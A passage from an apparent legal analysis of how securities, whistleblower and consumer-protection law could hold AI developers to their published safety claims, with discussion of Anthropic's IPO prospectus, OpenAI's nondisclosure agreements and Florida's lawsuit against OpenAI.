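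The companies in the stronger cases also had evidence contradicting their statements when they made them. Boeing's internal review had identified a problem before the press release. An AI company's safety statement might be fraudulent if an evaluator had warned of the danger by email before the company published it, but not merely because the model later turned out to be more dangerous than anyone expected.

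SEC rules push companies to publish a code of ethics, and the court in the Hewlett-Packard decision was reluctant to treat every breach of one as fraud. Developers could make a similar argument about their frameworks, since SB 53 requires them to publish one. But a framework usually describes what the company does before releasing a model, and SB 53 obliges the company to follow it. An investor could reasonably read "before deployment, models undergo a suite of evaluations" as describing a procedure rather than expressing values.

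If the evaluator's company, whose managers cancelled the outside bioweapons test, claims in its annual report that outside experts tested every flagship model, it has made a false statement of fact, and she has the records to prove it. A claim that the company takes "a rigorous approach to biological risks" is probably only puffery. In either case, somebody would still have to show that investors would have cared.

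### The AI cases so far

Securities cases about AI have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a total of $400,000. Delphia falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim. The SEC used rules specific to investment advisers, so neither case tested how Rule 10b-5 applies to AI.

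Albert Saniger founded Nate, a private company whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases automatically, and raised more than $42 million from investors. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused him of fraud, alleging that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

Tesla shareholders alleged that the company and Elon Musk had exaggerated how well and how safely its driver-assistance software worked. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed their complaint but let them amend it. She treated some of the statements as predictions or puffery, and found that the shareholders had not adequately shown that others were false or dishonest.

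Claims about catastrophic risk would often be harder to challenge than Saniger's. An app either completes a purchase automatically or it does not, but experts can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The easiest cases would be about procedure, such as whether a test took place, who carried it out and what they reported.

In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the dangers of their models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute about business practices rather than securities law, and the plaintiffs are advocacy groups, not defrauded shareholders.

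### How Anthropic's safety policy entered its prospectus

Shares in several leading AI developers now trade on stock exchanges. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company have been listed for years. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

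The differences between these companies affect materiality. Google could have a serious problem with one model and still earn most of its money from advertising. Anthropic's models are nearly its entire business, so a fact about their safety is more likely to matter to its shareholders.

Before an IPO, a US company files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. It includes the prospectus for investors, which lists "risk factors" that could harm the business. Anthropic filed its first version on October 26, 2026, with about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models might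 develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press (2026), *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*).

One risk factor concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company reaches this threshold if AI roughly doubles the rate at which its models improve, or if the company expects this to happen. The doubling must also be likely to lead to still faster progress. METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about how close the company was to the threshold in its August risk report.

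Anthropic changed this part of the filing twice in 15 days. In October it wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On November 2 it added that this had already happened. In the same amendment, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

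On November 10 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It said it had reached this conclusion from its expectations about future models and its "overall rate of progress", not from anything it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions and found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed it.

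The November 2 change also shows the practical effect of the Facebook decision. A company that has already failed to notice an acceleration in time should not describe such a failure as only a possibility. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change, but it corrected the kind of statement at issue in the Facebook decision.

Listing its shares changes Anthropic's liability for misdescribing its safety policy, but does not oblige the company to keep every promise in that policy, which is still voluntary. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. Section 11 also covers the omission of material facts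 that the SEC's rules require companies to disclose, including some omissions that Rule 10b-5 does not cover.

Section 11 applies to the text of the registration statement when it takes effect, so investors could not sue under that section over wording in an October draft that Anthropic had replaced by then. Anthropic could not defend its expectations about future models with the 1995 protection for forward-looking statements, because that protection excludes IPOs.

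The sentence about the threshold would still be hard to challenge. Whether Anthropic made a determination is a question of fact, but the strength of its grounds for expecting a doubling is largely a matter of opinion, so *Omnicare* would apply. Investors would have to show that the company did not believe its conclusion, or that it made the conclusion misleading by leaving out facts. The filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company had redacted them.

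The sentence was likely material because the threshold is, unusually, both a safety warning and a sign of commercial progress. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes using AI to build better AI as the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Understating the acceleration could hide a danger from investors, while overstating it could be the same kind of exaggeration that led to the charges against Saniger.

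Suppose an Anthropic researcher had internal figures from September showing that progress had already doubled, and her managers had accepted them. She could report that the company misled investors by writing that it had relied on expectations rather than observations. Anthropic could answer that the distinction was immaterial, because the policy treats an observed doubling and an expected one alike. The researcher might reply that investors would want to know whether the company had already lost control over its research or only expected to. Her argument would be reasonable but far from certain to succeed. It would be weak if her managers had rejected the figures for plausible reasons.

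City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Mowshowitz complains that the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A shareholder could argue that this was a half-truth if the company's experts privately thought the risk was so high. But the prospectus did name the risk, Hubinger gave his estimate publicly, where investors could hear it, and one leader's estimate is not necessarily the company's. He also said that the risk from current models was low. The shareholder would have a better argument if most of the safety leadership had given the same estimate in an internal memo and the prospectus's drafters had chosen to leave it out.

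Other passages would be easier to classify. Anthropic says on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its legal structure is consistent with its "commitment to" AI safety and responsibility, which is probably puffery. It also says there that an independent trust can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors, a claim that anyone with the company's charter can check.

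### Whether securities law should regulate AI safety

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine often jokes that everything is securities fraud. In the pattern he describes, a company does something harmful, the public finds out, the share price falls, and shareholders sue because the company had not told them. Critics think such suits turn securities law into a way of regulating corporate behavior in general, and that the judges and lawyers in charge know little about mines or aircraft and would know even less about AI.

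The law also compensates the wrong people. The Upper Big Branch mine explosion killed miners, but the $265 million settlement went to investors. A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. When a listed company pays damages, it also spends its current shareholders' money, and some of those shareholders may have been victims too.

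This mismatch would be especially large for AI. A shareholder can lose only the value of her shares, so an accident that bankrupts the developer costs her the same whether it kills a thousand people or a million. She might even profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and that AI companies need a second prospectus for the public. The law professor Ann Lipton argued more broadly in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020) that large companies should publish information designed for the public. SB 53 takes a modest step in that direction by requiring summaries of catastrophic risk assessments.

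Defenders of securities law can reply that it doesn't punish the harm itself. A company that causes a disaster has committed no fraud if it told investors the truth, and after *Macquarie* it can often avoid Rule 10b-5 liability by staying silent. Cigna and Hewlett-Packard show that courts reject attempts to turn general mismanagement into fraud. The public can also read what a company tells its shareholders, and Anthropic's disclosure about its threshold was useful to people who will never own its stock.

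The reply is stronger against the objection that everything becomes fraud than against the objection that the law protects the wrong people. A rule written for investors can make a developer describe its safety testing honestly, but the testing can still be inadequate. Cigna won partly because it had promised so little, so the rule may also give companies another reason to prefer vague promises.

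The law gives an employee a violation to report if her company has told investors something false and important about safety. But if the company openly tells them that it will skip outside tests to keep up with its competitors, she has no fraud to report, however dangerous the next model is.

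## Protection for employees who report securities fraud

Two federal laws may protect an employee who reasonably believes that her company misled investors about safety. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies mainly to public companies and protects complaints to a manager as well as to the government. Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act, which the Dodd-Frank Act added in 2010, also applies to private companies and can bring the employee a large reward, but only if she reports to the SEC.

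### What each law offers

The table compares the text of section 806, as given in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, with the text of section 21F of the Exchange Act, as given in the U.S. Code. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, investigates section 806 complaints for the Labor Department.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Dodd-Frank section 21F |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies that have registered securities or must file SEC reports, their consolidated subsidiaries, and their contractors | Any employer |
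| Recipients | A federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate | The SEC |
| Reasonable belief required | The conduct violates an SEC rule or a federal law against shareholder, securities, mail, wire or bank fraud | The information relates to a possible securities violation (under SEC rules) |
| Deadline | 180 days, by complaint to the Labor Department | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the key facts, and never more than ten; by lawsuit |
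| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees |
| Agreements to arbitrate | Not enforceable | No ban in the text |
| Award | None | 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects, if sanctions exceed $1 million |

The median Anthropic engineer earns about $280,000 a year, excluding equity. If she were out of work for two years, she could recover about $560,000 in lost salary under Sarbanes-Oxley, or about $1.1 million under Dodd-Frank, which doubles back pay. Either sum would be smaller if she found another job.

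An award could be much larger. If the SEC collected $200 million from a developer, as it did from Boeing, the employee whose information led to the case would receive between $20 million and $60 million. The largest award so far, in 2023, was almost $279 million. But SEC rules generally deny awards to employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit. That might exclude staff who check whether a developer follows its framework, although they would keep their protection from retaliation.

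### Whom to tell, and when

In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank does not protect an employee who complains only inside the company, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centers, said it had fired him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had no Dodd-Frank claim because he had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

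Under SEC rules, Dodd-Frank now protects employees from retaliation only if they reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation happened. An evaluator who complains to her manager, loses her job and only then writes to the SEC is not covered.

An employee can report anonymously through a lawyer, and the SEC must generally keep her identity confidential. But if a private developer fires her over an internal complaint without knowing that she has also written to the SEC, Dodd-Frank will probably not help her, because the company can't have been retaliating for a report it didn't know about. At a public company, section 806 would protect the internal complaint, and her earlier report to the SEC would probably entitle her to double back pay as well.

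Neither law protects employees who leak to the press. Boeing fired two auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about problems with the company's financial controls, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) the Ninth Circuit held that section 806 did not protect them.

### Proving retaliation

Section 806 divides the burden of proof much as the California laws do. The employee has to show that her report was a contributing factor in her punishment. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki* lists this among four elements, along with protected activity, the company's knowledge of it and an unfavorable action. Dodd-Frank's text does not include this test, which favors employees, so a claim for double back pay under Dodd-Frank may be harder to prove.

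In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities for UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew them, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury awarded him nearly $1 million, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors they had to find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement.

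The ruling should help AI safety staff. Suppose a manager moves an evaluator to a less important team because her warnings are upsetting her colleagues. He bears her no ill will, but her warnings still contributed to the transfer.

But in 2025, thirteen years after UBS fired Murray, the appeals court ordered a new trial in his case because the judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely. In the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley, 491 employees filed retaliation complaints, and the vast majority failed. Some later plaintiffs did much better; Zuckerman Law cites jury verdicts of $11 million and $5 million.

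### Contractors and staff abroad

Sarbanes-Oxley protects some employees of private companies because their employers work for public ones. The plaintiffs in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which involved a different Lawson from the California case, worked for private companies that advised or managed the Fidelity mutual funds, according to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*. The funds had public investors but no employees. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that section 806 protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The dissenting justices worried that the section might now protect a babysitter whose employer worked for a public company.

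Suppose Google hires a private firm to test a model and then tells shareholders that the firm found no danger. If a tester at the firm reports that this is false, the firm cannot legally fire her for it. An OpenAI employee might argue that she is protected too, because OpenAI is a contractor to Microsoft, which uses its models. Her argument would be plausible if she reported that Microsoft had misled its shareholders, but weak if OpenAI had made the false statement. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal judge refused to protect a contractor's employee who had reported that the contractor was overbilling its publicly traded client.

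Freelance testers probably have neither protection, because both laws protect employees. They can still receive an SEC award. Federal appeals courts have also refused to apply either protection to people working abroad for foreign subsidiaries, which could exclude many of Google DeepMind's staff in London.

### Before and after a stock market listing

Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing shows when an employee's protection changes. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on November 18 and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

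| Stage | Anthropic's dates | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, including after a confidential filing | Until October 25 | Usually no protection | Protection after a written report to the SEC |
| Public filing of the prospectus | October 26 | Usually no protection | No change |
| Registration takes effect | November 18 | Protection, including for internal reports | No change |
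| Shares begin trading | November 19 | Same protection | No change |

Filing for an IPO does not by itself make a company subject to section 806. Some other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley apply as soon as a company files a registration statement, but section 806 covers a company only if it has registered securities or a duty to file regular reports. That duty begins when the registration takes effect. An employee who found a false safety claim in the October prospectus could therefore complain about it to her manager several weeks before section 806 protected her for doing so, when a correction would have helped investors most.

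If Anthropic had fired her for that complaint on November 17, she would probably have had no Sarbanes-Oxley claim. If it had fired her on November 18, she probably would have had one, although the company could have argued that section 806 did not protect her complaint when she made it. She could have replied that the law forbids a public company from firing someone for reporting a breach of SEC rules, and that Rule 10b-5 already applied to Anthropic when it was private.

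The listing itself adds less protection. Listed companies must let employees complain anonymously to the board's audit committee, but only about accounting and auditing. The listing does create more opportunities for fraud, since a blog post or system card can now mislead people buying the shares that day.

Section 806 covers some private companies even without an IPO. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration*, a company with more than $10 million in assets may have to register its shares once it has 2,000 holders of record, although holders who received their shares as pay generally don't count. According to Securities Lawyer 101, a company that registers a public sale of bonds must also file reports, even if nothing is listed on an exchange. Employees can check the SEC's public database for such reports. OpenAI has filed only confidentially for an IPO, so most of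 its employees probably still depend on Dodd-Frank and state law.

Timing also matters in a lawsuit against xAI. Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned IPO (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). He relied on California law. xAI was private when it fired him, and the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint would have passed in March. His reported warnings were about discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, not what xAI had told its investors. An xAI engineer who gives the same warnings today works for a public company's subsidiary, but section 806 will not protect her unless she connects them to fraud.

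### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 protects an employee's ability to report. Under the rule, "no person may take any action to impede" someone from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Bishop points out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that these words could apply to anyone. The SEC has enforced the rule against private companies, including the energy company Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023.

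In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. Their lawyers followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on July 1. The letter alleged four violations, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm that represented them:

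- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves broke securities rules.
- Employees had to give up their right to whistleblower awards.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and present employees about the violations and their right to report. They also asked the SEC to direct OpenAI to correct its culture of secrecy.

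An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company wanted to protect its employees' rights, believed in rigorous debate about the technology, and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process (heise online's *OpenAI*). Removing these terms addressed the first allegation better than the other three, because an employee who is free to criticize the company could still need its consent to give the SEC a confidential document.

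Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime supporter of whistleblowers, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company had removed the restrictive terms, how often employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. He linked the agreements to a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. Outsiders are less likely to learn about such shortcuts if agreements stop staff from reporting them.

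The complaint has had few known results. The SEC had responded to the whistleblowers by mid-July 2024, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, but it was unclear whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether such complaints exist (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024). It does not appear to have announced any charges since.

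If the letter described the agreements correctly, the whistleblowers had a strong case. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the contractor KBR, which had threatened to discipline employees who discussed internal investigations without its lawyers' permission. KBR paid $130,000, even though the SEC knew of nobody the threat had silenced. Penalties have since grown, and J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with its clients.

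An employee worried about safety can report an illegal confidentiality clause as a violation in itself, and she can prove it by producing the contract. But only the SEC can enforce the rule against such clauses, and the rule covers only communication with the SEC.

### Frances Haugen's complaints about Facebook

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, showed how an employee can base a securities fraud complaint on conduct that may be legal. Before leaving that May, she copied thousands of pages of internal research on subjects such as hate speech and teenagers' mental health. US law generally does not hold social networks liable for what their users post, so her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC that compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research.

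In one complaint, Haugen's lawyers argued that Facebook had misled investors about hate speech. Facebook had stressed publicly that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found well over 90% before any user reported it. Its internal estimates were that it acted on only about 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures could be true, because the first counts only posts that Facebook removed. An AI developer could create the same problem by announcing that its filters catch 95% of the dangerous requests they are designed to recognize, when its staff believe those are a small share of all dangerous requests.

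Facebook said Haugen's documents gave a false picture of the company. Its shares fell by about 5% on October 4, the day after she revealed her identity on television. Its services also failed for about six hours that day, so it is hard to know how much investors cared about her evidence. She testified to the Senate on October 5. The company later told investors that it faced government investigations related to her disclosures, and an Ohio pension fund sued it for securities fraud. The SEC does not appear to have brought any case based on her complaints.

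Her complaints therefore did more to inform the public than to establish securities fraud. Much of what the public learned came from the documents she also gave to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. She had already left Facebook, so she never had to test her protection from dismissal.

### The cost of talking about investors

An employee who relies on these laws has to report possible fraud, even if her worry is public safety. For example, she could report that "our annual report says outside experts tested this model, and nobody outside did." If she tells her manager only that "this model could help someone make a biological weapon," her lawyer will struggle to argue later that she was reporting fraud against investors.

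*Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014) shows how a safety complaint can fail. A fire safety manager at AECOM, a large engineering company, reported that a colleague was letting designs go out marked as approved without proper review. He argued that this could expose the company to liability and so defraud its shareholders. The federal appeals court in New York did not require him to prove fraud, but it held that he had no reasonable basis to believe shareholders were being defrauded. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings apply to most leading AI developers, said in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009) that an employee's theory of shareholder fraud must at least approximate the basic elements of securities fraud.

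An employee whose only concerns are ones that Anthropic listed in its prospectus has no deception to report. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said in October 2026 that the agency's main concern about AI companies was "accurate disclosures about material information", according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

Showing that the company handles its risks carelessly would not help her much either. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told prospective investors in a video that "we very carefully address those risks". In context, he was describing what the company had to do, which a court would probably treat as an aspiration. She would have a stronger case if the prospectus described a danger as hypothetical after it had happened, or if it named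 a safeguard that did not exist.

Even if a report succeeds, the company may just correct its claim about a test without running the test. The SEC may share the employee's information with other regulators, who might be able to do more.

In *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013), the federal appeals court in Denver held that section 806 protects employees who report mail or wire fraud, even if the victims are not shareholders. On that reading, an employee of a public company could be protected for reporting that the company lied about safety to win customers, even if the lie was too small to matter to investors.

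## Safety claims that deceive consumers

A developer that lies about safety to win customers may break consumer protection law, even if the lie would not matter to an investor. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and every state has a similar law. These laws cover both private and publicly traded companies, and they apply to claims about child safety as well as catastrophic risk.

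### Deception and unfairness

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. The agency has to show three things:

1. The company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances could have drawn the false conclusion.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or how they used it.

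The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also does not have to prove actual injury, according to a legal outline published by ANA, the advertisers' trade association. The FTC's deception standard has no equivalent to SB 53's good-faith exception, so a claim can be deceptive even if the company made an honest mistake.

The FTC also holds a seller liable for a claim that reasonable consumers could take in two ways if one of them is false. Accurate text further down the page may not correct a misleading headline. OpenAI's late admission in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that some safeguards were missing would therefore help it less with the FTC than under SB 53, assuming consumers read the card.

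The agency generally ignores honest opinions whose limits ordinary people understand, and puffery, which is exaggeration they do not take seriously. But it once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in an advertisement for a television antenna, because the seller's other exaggerated claims made the phrase more believable.

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no statement about it. Under a definition that Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A developer that openly skips its safety tests has deceived nobody, but the FTC could argue that releasing the model was unfair. Consumers could not avoid harm from an engineered pandemic, for example, by choosing not to use the product. The agency would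 have more trouble showing that an unlikely catastrophe is "likely" in the legal sense and that it outweighs the benefits of a product that many people use every day.

### How privacy policies became enforceable

In the 1990s no general federal law required American websites to publish a privacy policy. Many did so voluntarily, and the FTC began to treat the policies as factual claims.

The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. GeoCities had promised not to share optional details from its membership form, such as income and marital status, without permission. The FTC alleged that marketers had received them anyway. GeoCities settled without paying a fine and accepted an order that forbade it to misrepresent how it used personal information.

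Two cases in 2002 extended the idea from sharing data to protecting it. In one, an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly had accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for messages about Prozac. The FTC argued that Eli Lilly's promise of confidentiality was deceptive because the company had not properly trained and supervised its staff. In the other, the FTC acted against Microsoft for exaggerating the security of its Passport sign-in service, even though the agency had found no breach.

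Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of misleading users about who could see their information. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The size of that penalty is a slightly misleading precedent because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5, but once a company is under an order, each violation can cost it more than $50,000. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency's main power to sue in court does not let it recover consumers' money.

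A developer might therefore face little penalty for its first false safety claim. The resulting order would matter more, since such orders usually last 20 years and can legally bind a company to its description of its own conduct.

### Whether the precedent covers safety frameworks

GeoCities was held accountable for its privacy policy because the claim in it was factual, described the company's own conduct, was made to customers while offering them a service, and was likely to affect their choices. A safety framework easily meets only some of these conditions.

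A safety commitment written in the present tense describes the company's conduct. If a developer's website says its models "undergo" evaluations before release, the developer in effect repeats that claim every day the sentence stays up. If managers cancel the evaluations and leave the sentence there, the company is making a false statement about what it does, as well as breaking a promise.

It is harder to say whether publishing a framework is part of selling a product. The FTC (2016) accepts that its policy on advertising applies only to commercial speech, and it decides what is commercial using factors from a tobacco case. In 1985 R.J. Reynolds paid newspapers to print an essay that disputed the evidence linking smoking to heart disease. The company called the essay opinion on a scientific question, but in 1988 the FTC refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The essay was a paid advertisement,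 it discussed the health effects of the company's product, and the company had a financial motive.

A safety framework also discusses the dangers of the company's products, and reassuring readers is good for business. But it is not a paid advertisement, much of it is written for regulators and researchers, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. The FTC would have a much easier case against a product page that repeated the framework's claims.

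A claim in a safety framework may be legally deceptive even if few consumers read it. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead, and it presumes that express claims are material. It brought a case against GeoCities over its privacy claims, even though most people do not read privacy policies. A hospital buying access for its staff might study a system card before signing, and the FTC would judge a claim aimed at such buyers by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For a $20 subscription, though, a company might rebut the presumption of materiality with a survey showing that hardly any subscribers had heard of its framework.

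The hardest condition to meet is that claims about catastrophic risk affect whether people buy the product. People who gave GeoCities their details had a personal reason to care how the company used them. But a consumer faces the same risk from an engineered pandemic whether or not she subscribes to a chatbot, and the chatbot writes her emails equally well even if nobody tested it for biological risks.

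However, consumers care about harm to others. Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars that secretly exceeded pollution limits, and most of the people exposed to the extra pollution did not own one. The FTC sued over the advertising, and in 2016 the company agreed to pay American buyers up to $10 billion in compensation. The FTC also presumes that claims about safety are material, and a developer that advertises its caution evidently expects this to attract some customers. This argument is good enough for a claim such as "independent experts found no serious biological risk", but it is weaker for a technical clause about which safeguards apply at which threshold.

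Rewriting its safety framework would protect a developer from liability better than rewriting a privacy policy protects a company that holds personal data. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for loosening its privacy policy and then applying the new version to data it had collected under the old one. Those customers could not take their data back. AI subscribers can usually cancel when a developer changes its promises, so a developer that clearly announces the change has probably not treated them unfairly.

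The FTC has already applied this reasoning to one AI safety claim. In November 2024, it accused Evolv Technologies of falsely advertising that its AI scanners could reliably detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Evolv sold the scanners to schools, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. That case differs from one about a model's potential for misuse, because a scanner that misses a knife fails at the job the customer bought it for, while a model that could help a terrorist may still be an excellent product for everybody else.

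The agency may not want to go much further. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in line with the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. States have been more willing to sue.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it violates almost any other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. California courts disagree on what makes a practice unfair to consumers. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, some require a connection to a policy in an existing law, and others apply the FTC's test.

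California's attorney general and many local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Since 2004, a private plaintiff has had to show that the practice cost her money or property, and she can recover only what she paid, not damages. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the buyers said they would not have bought them without the label. A paying subscriber who chose a chatbot because of a false claim about outside testing could make the same argument. A user of the free version would find it harder to show a loss.

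The Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful business practices might let a subscriber sue over a violation of SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law has its own remedies. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private group use the Unfair Competition Law to sue a supermarket chain over cigarette sales to minors, although the criminal statute the group relied on gave it no right to sue. The legislature can block such suits, as it did in the state's consumer privacy act, which says that its provisions cannot be the basis for a private suit under another law. SB 53 has no comparable sentence.

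A developer could answer that allowing private suits would upset the balance the legislature struck. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about insurance and does not let plaintiffs base these claims directly on the state's list of unfair insurance practices. But without clearer wording in SB 53, the subscriber still seems to have the better argument.

She would then have to show that the violation caused her to lose money. If the company falsely told her that a test took place, she could say she relied on that statement. If managers only cancelled a test she had never heard of, she would struggle to explain how the cancellation cost her money.

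Refunds could far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If a million Californians had each paid $20 a month for six months, they would have spent $120 million. A court would probably order only a partial refund, since they received a working chatbot, but even 1% of that total would be $1.2 million.

A private suit might also avoid SB 53's good-faith exception. The California Supreme Court distinguishes conduct that a law permits from conduct that it merely does not forbid, and only permission defeats a claim that a practice is unfair. A court could extend this distinction to deception and hold that a false statement made in good faith complied with SB 53 but still deceived consumers. A developer would reply that the exception amounts to permission.

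### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in what Attorney General James Uthmeier called the first such suit by a state. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Its deception claim relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which the test is almost word for word the FTC's.

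The table sets the main claims that Florida calls deceptive beside the evidence it offers against them.

| What OpenAI allegedly told consumers | What Florida says contradicts it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version does not check ages, and parental controls work only if families link their accounts. Researchers posing as teenagers obtained plans for drug use and self-injury |
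| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, gave it 1% to 2%, and later dissolved it |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months, and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time |
| ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks | AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news, and ChatGPT invented court cases that lawyers then cited |

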